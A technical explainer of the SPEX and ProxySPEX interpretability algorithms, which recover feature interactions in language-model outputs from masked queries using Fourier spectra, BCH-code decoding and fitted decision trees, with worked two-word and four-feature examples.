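# SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding interactions in language models from masked queries

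## Masked inputs, interactions and the Fourier expansion

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) and ProxySPEX are algorithms that explain a single output of a machine learning model, usually a large language model, by running the model thousands of times with parts of the input removed and recording how the output changes. Older methods mostly score each part of the input separately. SPEX and ProxySPEX also score groups of parts that matter in combination, even for inputs with hundreds of parts, which have too many possible groups to check them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first algorithm. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second, which needs about a tenth as many model runs by the paper's measurements. The two teams overlap heavily and work mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Identifying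 interactions at scale for LLMs* that the research is meant to serve model builders and the people affected by a model's decisions. For instance, a doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis has to be able to explain it to the patient.

A line from a film review shows why groups of words matter. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) gave the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to a version of BERT, a small language model, trained to judge whether a review is favourable. The model scored the sentence at +0.98, but at −0.96 when "never" was deleted. "Never" and "fails" each count as strongly negative alone, but together they make the sentence positive, and separate scores for the two words cannot express that.

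### From a masked input to a number

A feature is one unit of the input that an experimenter can remove, such as a word, a sentence, a document in a long prompt, or a patch of an image. The same mathematics applies when the units are attention heads inside the model or examples in its training set. Let n be the number of features. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, and S is the set of kept features. A six-word sentence has 2⁶ = 64 masks if each word is a feature, ranging from keeping every word to keeping none. The researchers remove a word by replacing it with a placeholder token, and an image patch by blurring it or blanking it out.

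The value function turns the model's response to a masked input into a single number, f(S). Choosing this function is easy for a classifier. Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, the raw score the model computes before it converts scores into probabilities.

Generated text is not a number, and the model may write a different sentence for every mask, so f(S) has to be defined indirectly. The usual solution is to run the model once on the full input, save its answer, and then measure how probable that answer is when the model is given only the features in S. The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token. Kang and colleagues negate it, so that a higher f(S) means the original answer is more likely. (Butler and colleagues write "perplexity" in the body of the ProxySPEX paper, but their appendix specifies the logarithm.) Because the value function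 measures the likelihood of the original answer rather than correctness, f(S) can fall even when a mask leads the model to a different wording that is just as correct.

Each evaluation of f(S) takes one model query, usually a single forward pass. Both algorithms need only these queries to explain an input, so they can work on a closed model that returns the relevant probabilities.

### Scores for single features, scores for groups

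A marginal attribution scores each feature individually and does not score groups. Two such scores, the Banzhaf and Shapley values, come from game theory, where the features are players and f(S) is what the team S achieves together. Both average the change in f when feature i joins a set T of other features, f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T). The Banzhaf value weights every set T equally, while the Shapley value gives each size of T the same total weight, so the Shapley values of all features add up to the difference between f on the full input and f on the empty one.

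People estimate marginal scores from a sample of masks. SHAP estimates Shapley values, commonly with a regression that puts most weight on masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. LIME fits a linear formula with few terms and gives more weight to masks close to the original input. LASSO is linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Butler and colleagues use LASSO as their marginal baseline because SHAP had predicted masked outputs much worse in the earlier SPEX experiments.

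An interaction is an effect of a group of features that is not the sum of the effects of its parts, and its order is the size of the group. For two features i and j, with the features in T already present, it is

f(T ∪ {i, j}) − f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T ∪ {j}) + f(T).

*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) interprets a positive result as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Its example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which determine a location only when a model has both. Two documents in a prompt are redundant when they contain the same fact. If either document alone raises f from 0 to 1 and adding the other has no further effect, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

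### The expansion, worked through for two words

SPEX and ProxySPEX both write f as a sum of simple functions, one for each possible group T of features. The function for T equals +1 when the mask keeps an even number of the features in T, and −1 when it keeps an odd number. Mathematicians call these parity functions, and the weight of each one in the sum is a Fourier coefficient, F(T). The formulas in the two directions are

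F(T) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| f(S)

f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

where |S∩T| counts the features of T that the mask keeps. The first formula goes through all 2ⁿ masks, flips the sign of f(S) whenever that count is odd, and takes the average. The second adds the weighted parity functions up again and returns f exactly. No information goes missing on the way, whatever f is. The full set of coefficients is the spectrum of f.

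Consider a model whose only inputs are the words "never" and "fails", with rounded scores in place of BERT's. Its output f is 0 with neither word, −1 with either word alone, and +1 with both. The table lists the four masks, the sign of each parity function, and, in the last column, the best prediction from a formula with no term for the pair.

| Words kept | f(S) | Sign for "never" | Sign for "fails" | Sign for the pair | Best fit without the pair |
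|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.75 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| "fails" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| both | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.25 |

The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f, (0 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = −1/4. For "never", multiplying the f column by the signs and averaging gives (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/4, and "fails" has the same coefficient by symmetry. The coefficient for the pair is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = +3/4, three times the magnitude of either word's coefficient.

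Keeping a feature changes its parity function from +1 to −1, so a negative coefficient on a single feature means that keeping it raises the output on average. The Banzhaf value is therefore −2F({i}), which is +0.5 for each word here. Direct calculation gives the same value, since "never" changes the score by −1 when "fails" is absent and by +2 when it is present. With only two features, the Shapley value is also +0.5. A marginal method thus gives both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which is what Kang and colleagues describe for the real sentence in the SPEX paper. The average of +0.5 is correct, but it doesn't show that each word's effect changes sign depending on whether the other is present.

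For a group T of any size, (−2)^|T| F(T) is the average interaction over all settings of the remaining features. For the pair, this is 4 × 3/4 = 3, matching the four-term formula above. For the two redundant documents it is −1, so for pairs the sign of the coefficient distinguishes synergy from redundancy.

How much does a marginal explanation lose? The measure in this literature is faithfulness, or R², the share of the variance of f that an approximation f̂ predicts:

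R² = 1 − Σ_S (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ_S (f(S) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the mean of f over all masks. An R² of 1 means that f̂ predicts every masked output exactly. At 0 it does no better than always predicting the mean, and below 0 it does worse. In the example, the best fit without the pair misses each of the four outputs by 0.75, so the squared errors sum to 4 × 0.5625 = 2.25. The squared deviations from the mean sum to 2.75, so R² = 1 − 2.25/2.75 = 2/11, or about 0.18. LIME, SHAP and LASSO may give the two words different scores, but if they predict by adding single-word scores, none of them can achieve a higher R².

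The same figure follows from the spectrum without any fitting. Excluding the empty set, the squared coefficients sum to the variance of f, which is 1/16 + 1/16 + 9/16 = 11/16. The two single words account for 2/16 of it and the pair for the rest. Real inputs have too many masks (2ⁿ) to test them all, so the researchers estimate R² on random masks not used to fit the explainer, with 10,000 per input in the SPEX experiments and 1,000 in the ProxySPEX ones. The discussion of the results considers whether predicting outputs under random masks is what a user wants from an explanation.

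### The cost of listing every group

Before SPEX, game theorists had extended Shapley and Banzhaf values to interaction indices, which score every group of features up to some maximum size d. Several such indices exist because the axioms that single out the Shapley value for individual features do not single out one index for groups. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) resolved this by requiring the scores to give the best fit to f. Shapley and Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to f under two different weightings of the masks. If the approximation can also include products of up to d features, its coefficients under the same weightings are the Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf indices.

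The number of coefficients is a problem. A fit up to order d has one unknown for each group of at most d features, and Tsai and colleagues give the count as the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose j" for j from 0 to d. For fixed d, this grows like n^d. With 20 features and groups of up to three, there are 1,351 unknowns. A 300-word film review has 45,151 at order two and about 4.5 million at order three. With 100 features and order five, there are about 79 million, and the regression has to include all those groups even if only a few dozen matter.

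Exact calculation needs a query for every mask. Muschalik and colleagues stored complete results for games of up to 16 players, and a 16-player game takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 evaluations. They found evaluating every mask prohibitive for larger games, so they used cases with a known formula instead.

This is why the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers put the limit of earlier interaction methods at around 20 features. That number is a rule of thumb, and the limit depends on the order of the interactions. In the SPEX experiments, Kang and colleagues could run fourth-order Faith-Banzhaf on inputs of up to 15 features, third-order up to 31 and second-order up to 63. By the count above, the largest of those regressions had roughly 5,000 unknowns. The limit also reflects the methods available at the time. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies and Baniecki, 2026) reports estimating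 such indices with thousands of features, using a tree-based proxy.

To get past the listing problem, SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that most of the list is empty. A spectrum is sparse if only a few of its coefficients are large, and low-degree if the large ones belong to small groups. If both hold, a short sum can stand in for f:

f̂(S) = Σ_{T in K} (−1)^|S∩T| F̂(T)

where K is a small collection of groups and F̂(T) the estimated coefficient of each. This short sum is the surrogate, and it is the explanation that both algorithms return. The hard part is finding K without going through all the candidates. SPEX does it by designing the masks around an error-correcting code, and ProxySPEX by fitting decision trees to the outputs of random masks.

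The assumption can be checked directly on short inputs. With about 20 features there are around a million coefficients, few enough to compute in full. Kang and colleagues did this in 2024 for a breast cancer classifier and two BERT models, one judging sentiment and one answering multiple-choice questions. In all three cases a few thousand coefficients were enough to bring R² close to 1, and in nearly all cases small groups of features sufficed. However, these coefficients were in a different basis from the Fourier one, and three tasks at n ≈ 20 do not show what happens at n = 300, where the spectrum has 2³⁰⁰ entries and cannot be checked directly. The evidence there is indirect. If a short surrogate predicts the outputs of unseen masks well, the spectrum must be close to sparse. Kang and colleagues list among the limits of SPEX that it can fail when this structure is missing.

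### Why parity functions and not ANDs

Parity is an unnatural way to describe language, since people reading a review don't check whether it contains an even number of the words "never" and "fails". The AND function is more natural. It equals 1 if the mask keeps every feature in a group and 0 otherwise. The coefficients for AND functions make up the Möbius transform. In the two-word example they are 0 for the empty set, −1 for each word and +3 for the pair, so each word lowers the score by 1 and having both adds a further 3. The Berkeley group's 2024 method used this basis. If there is no noise and the K non-zero coefficients are in random positions, it recovers them with a number of queries proportional to K times n.

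A year later the same researchers wrote in the SPEX paper that this method fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. Even a deterministic model can produce this noise, because real spectra are only approximately sparse. The thousands of small coefficients that a sparse method treats as zero add up to a disturbance in every f(S) it measures.

Parity functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks, so each Fourier coefficient can be estimated without regard to the others. AND functions are not orthogonal because they overlap. For example, whenever the AND of "never" and "fails" equals 1, the AND of "never" alone also equals 1. An error in one coefficient can therefore affect others. If every f(S) carries an independent error with variance σ², the error in a Fourier coefficient has variance σ²/2ⁿ, because the coefficient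 is an average over all 2ⁿ masks. These variances add up to σ² over all 2ⁿ coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of a group of k features is a sum of 2^k values of f with alternating signs and no division, so its error has variance 2^k σ². Over all groups, these variances add up to 3ⁿ σ², or 729σ² for a sentence of six words. These figures only illustrate the mechanism and do not measure either algorithm's error, since neither algorithm computes a full transform.

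The 2024 paper included a version with a proof of recovery under noise, but its noise model adds a disturbance of fixed strength to the Möbius coefficients of the subsampled function, after the amplification step. The paper noted that working with large models would probably require a more robust method, to handle interactions that are small but not zero.

An AND of k features is a single term in the Möbius basis but becomes 2^k terms in the parity basis, one for each subset of those features, all with coefficients of the same size. An AND of three features takes eight parity terms, and an AND of five takes 32. The low-degree assumption keeps this number manageable by keeping k small.

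A user can convert the surrogate's Fourier coefficients into other measures without querying the model again. The Möbius coefficient of a group T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of F over T and all the groups that contain it. For "never" that gives −2 × (−1/4 + 3/4) = −1, and for the pair 4 × 3/4 = 3, as before. Similar formulas give Shapley values and the Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf indices.

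## How SPEX decodes interactions from designed masks

SPEX chooses all its masks before running the model. Kang and colleagues arrange the masks so that a decoder for an error-correcting code, used by engineers to repair garbled transmissions, can turn the model's outputs into a list of groups with their Fourier coefficients. They adapted SPRIGHT, an algorithm that Li, Bradley, Pawar and Ramchandran published in 2014 for recovering sparse spectra from noisy samples. (Ramchandran also co-wrote the SPEX paper.) The original SPRIGHT failed on every problem in the SPEX paper.

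The steps are easiest to follow with strings of bits. For four features, the string 1100 can stand for the group {1, 2}, or for the mask that keeps features 1 and 2 and removes the other two. Let m be a mask, k a group and |k| the order of the group. Strings add bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0, and adding 0100 to a mask switches feature 2 from kept to removed or back again. The product ⟨m, k⟩ is 1 if the mask keeps an odd number of the group's features and 0 if it keeps an even number. In this notation the Fourier expansion is

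f(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

### Adding coefficients together in bins

SPEX draws a matrix M with b rows and n columns, filled with random zeros and ones. Each row is a mask, and adding the rows together in every possible combination gives 2^b masks. With b = 8, the main setting in the experiments, there are 256 of them, and apart from the empty one each keeps about half of the features. If a string ℓ of b bits records which rows went into a mask, the mask is Mᵀℓ, and the expansion becomes

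f(Mᵀℓ) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨ℓ,Mk⟩ F(k)

The string Mk has only b bits, one for each row of M, and a bit is 1 when that row contains an odd number of the group's features. Two groups with the same Mk have the same sign on all 256 masks, so these outputs cannot tell them apart. A Fourier transform over the 2^b outputs therefore gives 2^b totals, one for each possible string j:

U(j) = Σ F(k), over all groups k with Mk = j

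Each total is the sum of the coefficients in one bin. Signal processing calls this mixing aliasing. When a recorder samples a sound too slowly, a high tone and a low tone can produce the same samples. Every coefficient falls into exactly one bin, so for a 300-word review the 256 bins contain all 2³⁰⁰ coefficients, about 2²⁹² in each. That many coefficients can't be recovered from one total, so the method relies on nearly all of them being close to zero. A typical bin then contains at most one large coefficient.

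Suppose f is a function of four features with three non-zero coefficients, 3 on {1, 2}, 1 on {1, 4} and 1 on {3}. Let the rows of M be 1010 and 0101. The four masks are then 0000, 1010, 0101 and 1111, and the values of f on them are 5, −5, −3 and 3. Both {1, 2} and {1, 4} share one feature with each row, so they go to bin 11, while {3} shares a feature only with the first row and goes to bin 10. The total in bin 11 is the average of f after flipping its sign for the two masks made from a single row, which is (5 + 5 + 3 + 3)/4 = 4. This is the sum of the coefficients 3 and 1, but we can't tell from the total alone how many groups are in the bin or which they are.

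With the rows 1100 and 0011 instead, {1, 2} goes to bin 00, {1, 4} to bin 11 and {3} to bin 01, so all three are in separate bins.

### Shifts that identify the group

To find out which group is in a bin, SPEX repeats the 2^b queries after adding a fixed pattern p to every mask. This shift leaves each group in the same bin but multiplies its coefficient by (−1)^⟨p,k⟩:

U_p(j) = Σ (−1)^⟨p,k⟩ F(k), over all groups k with Mk = j

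The simplest patterns contain one feature each. Shifting by feature 2 reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group includes feature 2 and leaves the others unchanged. If a bin contains a single group, the features whose shifts reverse its total are exactly the members of that group. The table lists the example's totals for both matrices and all four single-feature shifts.

| Rows of M | Bin | Groups in the bin | No shift | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 | Shift 4 |
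|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010, 0101 | 11 | {1, 2} and {1, 4} | 4 | −4 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1010, 0101 | 10 | {3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1100, 0011 | 00 | {1, 2} | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1100, 0011 | 11 | {1, 4} | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1100, 0011 | 01 | {3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the bin with two groups, shifts 1 and 2 reverse the sign of the total, so decoding the signs gives {1, 2}. This is the group with the larger coefficient, which determines the sign under every shift because 3 is greater than 1. The uneven magnitudes are evidence that the bin contains something else, since a single group would produce the same magnitude each time. If both groups had a coefficient of 1, the row would be 2, −2, 0, 2, 0, and the zeros would leave features 2 and 4 without a sign.

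The example uses two matrices with four masks each over five rounds (one without a shift), for a total of 40 evaluations. Four features have only 16 possible masks, so this saves no queries, and removing the repeats still leaves 14. SPEX saves queries only with many more features, because the number of queries it makes grows far more slowly than the number of possible masks.

### Fewer shifts with a BCH code

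Single-feature shifts don't scale well either. A thousand-word document would need a thousand of them, each with 256 queries per matrix, and a single misread sign would add a feature to the group or remove one. Most of these shifts are unnecessary if the large coefficients belong to small groups. A thousand features form about 8 trillion groups of up to five, and 43 yes-or-no answers are enough in principle to identify one, since 2⁴³ is slightly larger.

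SPEX comes close to that number with a BCH code, named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem. In ordinary use, a sender takes a message of n bits and appends p check bits, each recording whether a certain subset of the message contains an odd number of ones. The receiver can restore all n + p bits if at most t of them arrive wrong. Each row of a matrix P marks one of the p subsets. SPEX uses these rows as its shifts, so the sign of a bin under shift i gives check bit i of the "message" k. Together, the shifts give the string of check bits Pk, which Kang and colleagues call the signature of the group.

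The smallest case has t = 1, four features and three shifts, which are the feature sets {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. Feature 1 is in the first two sets, so its check bits are 110. Features 2, 3 and 4 have check bits 101, 011 and 111, so three signs are enough to tell the four features apart. They are not enough once pairs are allowed, because the check bits of {1, 2} are 110 + 101 = 011, the same as those of feature 3 alone.

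A code with a larger t removes this ambiguity for groups of up to t features. Any two valid words of a BCH code that corrects t errors differ in at least 2t + 1 positions. (The SPEX appendix reverses this relation.) If two different groups of at most t features had the same check bits, their words would differ only in the message part, in at most 2t positions, which is fewer than the code allows.

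A code whose words have 2^m − 1 bits needs at most m × t check bits, which is about t log₂ n when n is large. Kang and colleagues set t = 5 throughout. Their sample counts imply 20 shifts for inputs of up to 11 features, 40 for up to 215, 50 for up to 973 and 55 for up to 1,992. This is almost twice as many shifts as the single-feature scheme needs at 11 features, but about a twentieth as many at 973.

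Earlier work on sparse Fourier transforms also used BCH codes. Hsieh, Lu and Pei (2014), in *Sparse Fast Fourier Transform for Exactly and Generally K-Sparse Signals by Downsampling*, treated aliasing in the ordinary Fourier transform as a BCH decoding problem over complex numbers. They found such codes sensitive to noise, and for signals that were only approximately sparse they combined part of the decoding with a different solver. The signals SPEX decodes from language models are always only approximately sparse.

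### Decoding when the signs are unreliable

Suppose that a bin contains one large coefficient, F(k*), among a great many small ones. SPEX divides each shifted total by the unshifted one, which gives

U_p(j) / U_0(j) = A × (−1)^⟨p,k*⟩ + w_p

Here U_0(j) is the total without a shift, A is a scale factor shared by all shifts, and w_p is the combined contribution of the other coefficients, which varies by shift. These small coefficients are real, but the decoder handles them like measurement error, an approach engineers call treating interference as noise. In the bin with two groups, A is 3/4 and w_p is either +1/4 or −1/4, so the four ratios are −1, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. SPEX decodes a negative ratio as a check bit of 1 and a positive ratio as 0.

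If F(k*) is larger in magnitude than all the other coefficients in its bin combined, every check bit is correct. Otherwise, some may be wrong. An error in the unshifted total is worse than an error in a shifted one because the unshifted total is the denominator of every ratio. If interference reverses its sign, every check bit flips.

The decoder then needs a full word of n + p bits, but the queries supply only the p check bits. SPEX fills the message part with zeros. This works because k* is a short list of features in a long input, so a string of zeros is already nearly right, and it is wrong in exactly |k*| places. If e is the string of misread check bits (the paper calls it **n**), the assembled word differs from the correct one in |e| + |k*| positions. The paper's Lemma A.1 follows immediately: the decoder recovers k* whenever

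|e| + |k*| ≤ t

With t = 5, the decoder can therefore correct four misread signs for a single feature, three for a pair, one for a group of four, and none for a group of five. Kang and colleagues call this joint source-channel coding because one code both compresses the list of features in a group and protects it against errors. High-order interactions have the least protection, even though they need it most if their coefficients are small.

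SPEX decodes the assembled word with a standard routine used to correct errors in telecommunications. The routine treats the word as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at 2t points of a finite field. A valid word gives zero at every point, so any nonzero values depend only on the errors. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds the shortest polynomial that could have produced those values, and the roots of this second polynomial mark the wrong positions. Chien search then finds the roots by trying every position in turn. At each wrong position in the message part, the decoder put a zero where the true bit is a one, which means that the corresponding feature belongs to the group.

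Turning each ratio into a 0 or 1 loses information, because a ratio of −0.98 almost certainly has the correct sign, while one of −0.02 could easily have been positive. SPEX therefore uses a Chase decoder, which treats the size of each ratio as a measure of confidence. The decoder lists the most likely sets of check bits by altering the least certain ones, then runs the standard routine on each set until one yields a valid group. In the bin with two groups, the uncertain ratios are those for features 2 and 4, the features on which {1, 2} and {1, 4} differ. The Chase decoder lets SPEX recover some groups that violate the condition in Lemma A.1.

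The ratio would be a proper measure of confidence, proportional to the log-odds of the bit, if A equaled 1 and the interference followed a bell curve with the same spread under every shift. Nobody knows the distribution of the interference in a language model, and Kang and colleagues call their rule a practical heuristic. They chose a Chase decoder for simplicity, and mention that faster soft decoders with comparable performance exist.

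### Subtracting what the decoder has found

A single matrix leaves some large coefficients in the same bin. SPEX therefore uses C = 3 independent random matrices with the same shifts, which gives 768 bins at b = 8, and it passes information between the bins. This takes about C × 2^b × t log n queries, or some 35,000 for a 300-word review.

The decoder goes through all the bins and runs two tests on every group it finds. First, the group must belong in the bin where it was found, meaning Mk = j. A group decoded in error passes this test by chance about once in 256 times. Second, the group's signature must correlate strongly with the totals in the bin. The published pseudocode sets the threshold at 0.9. For {1, 2} in the crowded bin of the example, the correlation is about 0.95 if measured as the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers.

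For a group that passes, SPEX estimates the coefficient by multiplying each shifted total by the matching sign in the group's signature and averaging the results. Coefficients of other groups largely cancel in this average because their signs follow a different pattern. In the example, the estimate for {1, 2} is (4 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 3, which is exactly right even though {1, 4} is in the same bin. If the decoder finds the group in bins of several matrices, SPEX averages the estimates.

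SPEX then calculates which bin the group falls into under each of the three matrices and subtracts the group's contribution from all three bins, including those where the decoder did not find it. Subtracting 3 × the signature of {1, 2} from the crowded bin changes the row 4, −4, −2, 4, 2 into 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Those are the signs of {1, 4}, which is now alone in the bin with a coefficient of 1. SPEX decodes the changed bins again and repeats the process until it finds nothing new.

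This example doesn't need the second matrix, because 3 is large enough relative to 1 for the first to suffice. The second matrix becomes essential when the coefficients are equal. If both groups have a coefficient of 1, the bin they share in the first matrix is unreadable, but the second matrix puts each group in its own bin. Subtracting either group from the shared bin then makes the other readable.

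Computer scientists call this message passing, because it can be drawn as a network in which bins send estimates to groups and groups send corrections back. Communications engineers use the same procedure to separate several transmitters on one frequency. They decode the strongest signal, subtract it and repeat the process on what remains. In both settings, a decoding mistake can cause errors in later rounds. If SPEX accepts a wrong group, it subtracts from three bins a pattern they never contained, and later rounds have to decode what is left. The two tests exist mainly to prevent this.

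### When the premises hold

The procedure depends on a sparse spectrum, on each large coefficient dominating a bin at some stage, and on large coefficients belonging to groups of at most t features. Most of the evidence for sparsity in long inputs comes from methods that assume it. Butler and colleagues took spectra that SPEX had recovered for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with 60 to 85 features, and kept only the largest coefficients. About 200 were often enough to match the faithfulness of a much larger set. However, they had first run SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, so they tested only surrogates that already worked. The results therefore show that a good surrogate can usually be shortened, but not how often one exists.

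Learning theory also gives a reason to expect sparsity. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (2024) builds on the work of Yang and Salman and of Valle-Perez and colleagues, who found through proofs and experiments that fully connected networks with 0/1 inputs tend to learn low-degree, and therefore sparse, functions. Kang and colleagues also cite both works. But the proofs do not cover a transformer reading a review with half its words replaced by placeholders, so at best they make the assumption plausible.

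Whether one coefficient dominates its bin depends partly on chance and partly on b. Two given groups land in the same bin of a random matrix with probability 2^−b, or 1/256 at b = 8. Suppose 100 coefficients matter, roughly the average number SPEX returned for reviews of 256 to 511 words. Each one then has a bin to itself in a given matrix with probability (255/256)⁹⁹, or about 68%. It shares its bin in all three matrices only about 3% of the time, and subtraction can still recover many of those coefficients. Sparse spectra of this size should therefore cause few problems, provided that all other coefficients are small.

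The small coefficients act as noise that limits how small a coefficient SPEX can decode. If together they make up 20% of the variance of f and spread evenly over 256 bins, each bin receives about 0.08% of the variance as noise. A coefficient that accounts for much less than that will be hard to decode, however many others SPEX removes first. At b = 4, the setting with the fewest queries in the experiments, there are only 16 bins, and each receives 1.25%. Increasing b by one halves the noise per bin and doubles the number of queries. This calculation is rough, since the leftover variance does not spread evenly in practice, but it explains why b has such an effect on the number of queries needed.

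AND interactions strain the premise that one term dominates. A five-feature AND has 32 equal parity terms, which form 496 pairs. At b = 8, about two of these pairs should collide in each matrix, and neither term in a colliding pair dominates. The other matrices usually resolve the problem. Still, a model whose behaviour is simple to state, such as "the answer is correct if it can see all five of these sentences", is one of the harder cases for SPEX, because it has many equal coefficients and because the largest of the 32 groups has order five, where the decoder cannot tolerate a single misread sign.

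Under the paper's construction, the decoder can only return groups of up to t features, because it changes at most t positions in a word whose message part is all zeros. A larger group either acts as noise in its bin, or the decoder confuses it with a smaller one, as the t = 1 code confused {1, 2} with {3}. When two groups have identical check bits, the correlation test can't detect the mistake, because the wrong group matches the data perfectly. The bin test still works most of the time, as in the example, where {1, 2} and {3} belong in different bins with either matrix.

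The cap also means that we cannot tell from SPEX's output whether higher-order interactions matter. Their effect would show up only indirectly, as variance the surrogate fails to predict. The SPEX code in shapiq, Muschalik and colleagues' open-source Python library for Shapley and Banzhaf interactions, defaults to t = 5. The code's developers comment that they typically find little value in going beyond 5. They also call t a soft limit and warn that the algorithm may return groups of any order, which does not fit the paper's construction and may reflect a difference in the implementation.

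No theorem covers the full decoding procedure. Kang and colleagues write that they concentrate on applications and leave theoretical analysis to future work. Lemma A.1 concerns a single bin and assumes a known limit on the number of misread signs. It does not establish how many signs a language model's small coefficients will corrupt, or whether repeated subtraction will recover all the large coefficients. On their poster for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, Kang and colleagues suggest analysing the procedure with density evolution, a technique for predicting when message-passing decoders succeed. The technique exists for codes of this kind, but it normally assumes randomly placed non-zero entries and independent noise. Neither assumption holds for language, where the subsets of an important group tend to be important too.

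Without a guarantee, a user can check each surrogate on masks that SPEX did not use. A low R² means that either the decoding failed or the spectrum was not sparse enough, but it does not distinguish between the two. SPEX also chooses its masks in advance, so it cannot follow a failure with new queries for the bins it could not decode. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing masks adaptively, based on earlier outputs, to reduce the number of queries.

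### Small inputs and later versions

The researchers acknowledge that SPEX's decoding procedure is not worth its complexity for short inputs. When n is not too large and the order is low, they suggest listing every group up to that order and fitting all the Fourier coefficients directly with LASSO. This fit has as many unknowns as the Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf regressions, which use AND functions instead. The researchers observed that the Fourier version usually gave more faithful surrogates and attributed this to the properties of the Fourier transform.

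The two sets of functions can express the same surrogates, because ANDs and parities up to a given order convert into one another. With enough data, plain least squares would therefore give identical predictions in either basis. The advantage must come from how the fit behaves with limited data and from the LASSO penalty, which favours surrogates with few terms and so gives different results in the two bases. Kang and colleagues remark that a more refined SPEX would use n and the maximum order to choose between this direct fit and the full decoder, which the published algorithm does not do.

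Users can run SPEX with more queries than there are masks without noticing. In shapiq's demonstration of the method, which is by Kang and colleagues, SPEX makes 384 queries to explain a function of eight features, which has only 256 masks. In the original code, basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer* (2024), the example for "Her acting never fails to impress" sets a budget of 1,000 queries for a sentence with 64 masks. Evaluating every mask once would take fewer queries in both cases and give the exact spectrum.

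The paper's claims have changed little since it first appeared in February 2025. Kang and colleagues presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations that spring and published it in the ICML proceedings in July, with the same abstract both times. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) also call their method a "spectral explainer", but it looks for one small set of features that accounts for a classifier's behaviour across all inputs. They prove that the set it finds is probably close to the best.

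An early release of basics-lab's code package offered only SPEX. By March 2026, the package also had options to run ProxySPEX and to cap the order of the interactions, but SPEX remained the default. Its maintainers now recommend the versions of both algorithms in shapiq, which is maintained more frequently. On their front page, shapiq's developers recommend ProxySPEX for large-scale problems.

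## How ProxySPEX reads interactions out of fitted trees

SPEX decodes each group separately, so finding large coefficients for "never" and "fails" does not help it find the pair. It also chooses all its masks in advance, so it can't follow up on a promising word. ProxySPEX uses signs of importance in smaller groups to help find larger ones. It queries the model on random masks, fits decision trees to the outputs, and converts the trees into a list of groups with Fourier coefficients. This takes fewer queries than SPEX, but the spectrum has to be hierarchical as well as sparse, meaning that a group with a large coefficient usually has subsets with large coefficients too.

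### Hierarchy and how to measure it

In their spotlight poster on ProxySPEX at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), Butler and colleagues list sparsity, low degree and hierarchy as separate properties of influential interactions. Sparsity concerns how many coefficients are large, low degree concerns the size of their groups, and hierarchy concerns how those groups are related.

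Sparsity and hierarchy don't imply each other. If the only large coefficient belongs to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, the spectrum is sparse but not hierarchical, because none of that group's smaller subsets has a large coefficient. If all 2ⁿ coefficients are equally large, the spectrum is hierarchical, because every group's subsets also have large coefficients, but it is not sparse.

Hierarchy narrows the search through the 4.5 million groups of up to three words in a 300-word review. If 30 single words have large coefficients, and a pair matters only if it contains at least one of them, there are 8,535 pairs to consider. If 30 of those pairs matter, and a triple matters only if it contains at least one of them, there are at most 8,940 triples to consider. Together with the 300 single words, the search covers fewer than 18,000 groups.

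Butler and colleagues define three measures of hierarchy. Each one starts from Top(k), the k groups whose coefficients are largest in magnitude. The direct subset rate removes one feature at a time from each of these groups and checks whether the smaller group is also in Top(k):

DSR(f, k) = (1/k) Σ_{T in Top(k)} (1/|T|) × (number of features i in T for which T \ {i} is in Top(k))

The empty set has no feature to remove, so it counts as 1 by convention.

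The staircase rate is the share of groups in Top(k) that one can build from the empty set by adding one feature at a time without leaving Top(k). The strong hierarchy rate is the share of groups whose subsets are all in Top(k). For a group of five features, a staircase needs only five smaller groups in Top(k), one of each size from zero to four, while strong hierarchy needs all 31 smaller subsets.

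In the paper's example, k = 4 and the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Removing feature 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is in the list, but removing feature 1 leaves {3}, which is not.

| Group | Direct subsets present | Staircase | All subsets present |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1 (by convention) | yes | yes |
| {1} | 1 | yes | yes |
| {2} | 1 | yes | yes |
| {1, 3} | 1/2 | yes, through {1} | no, {3} is missing |
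| Rate | 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |

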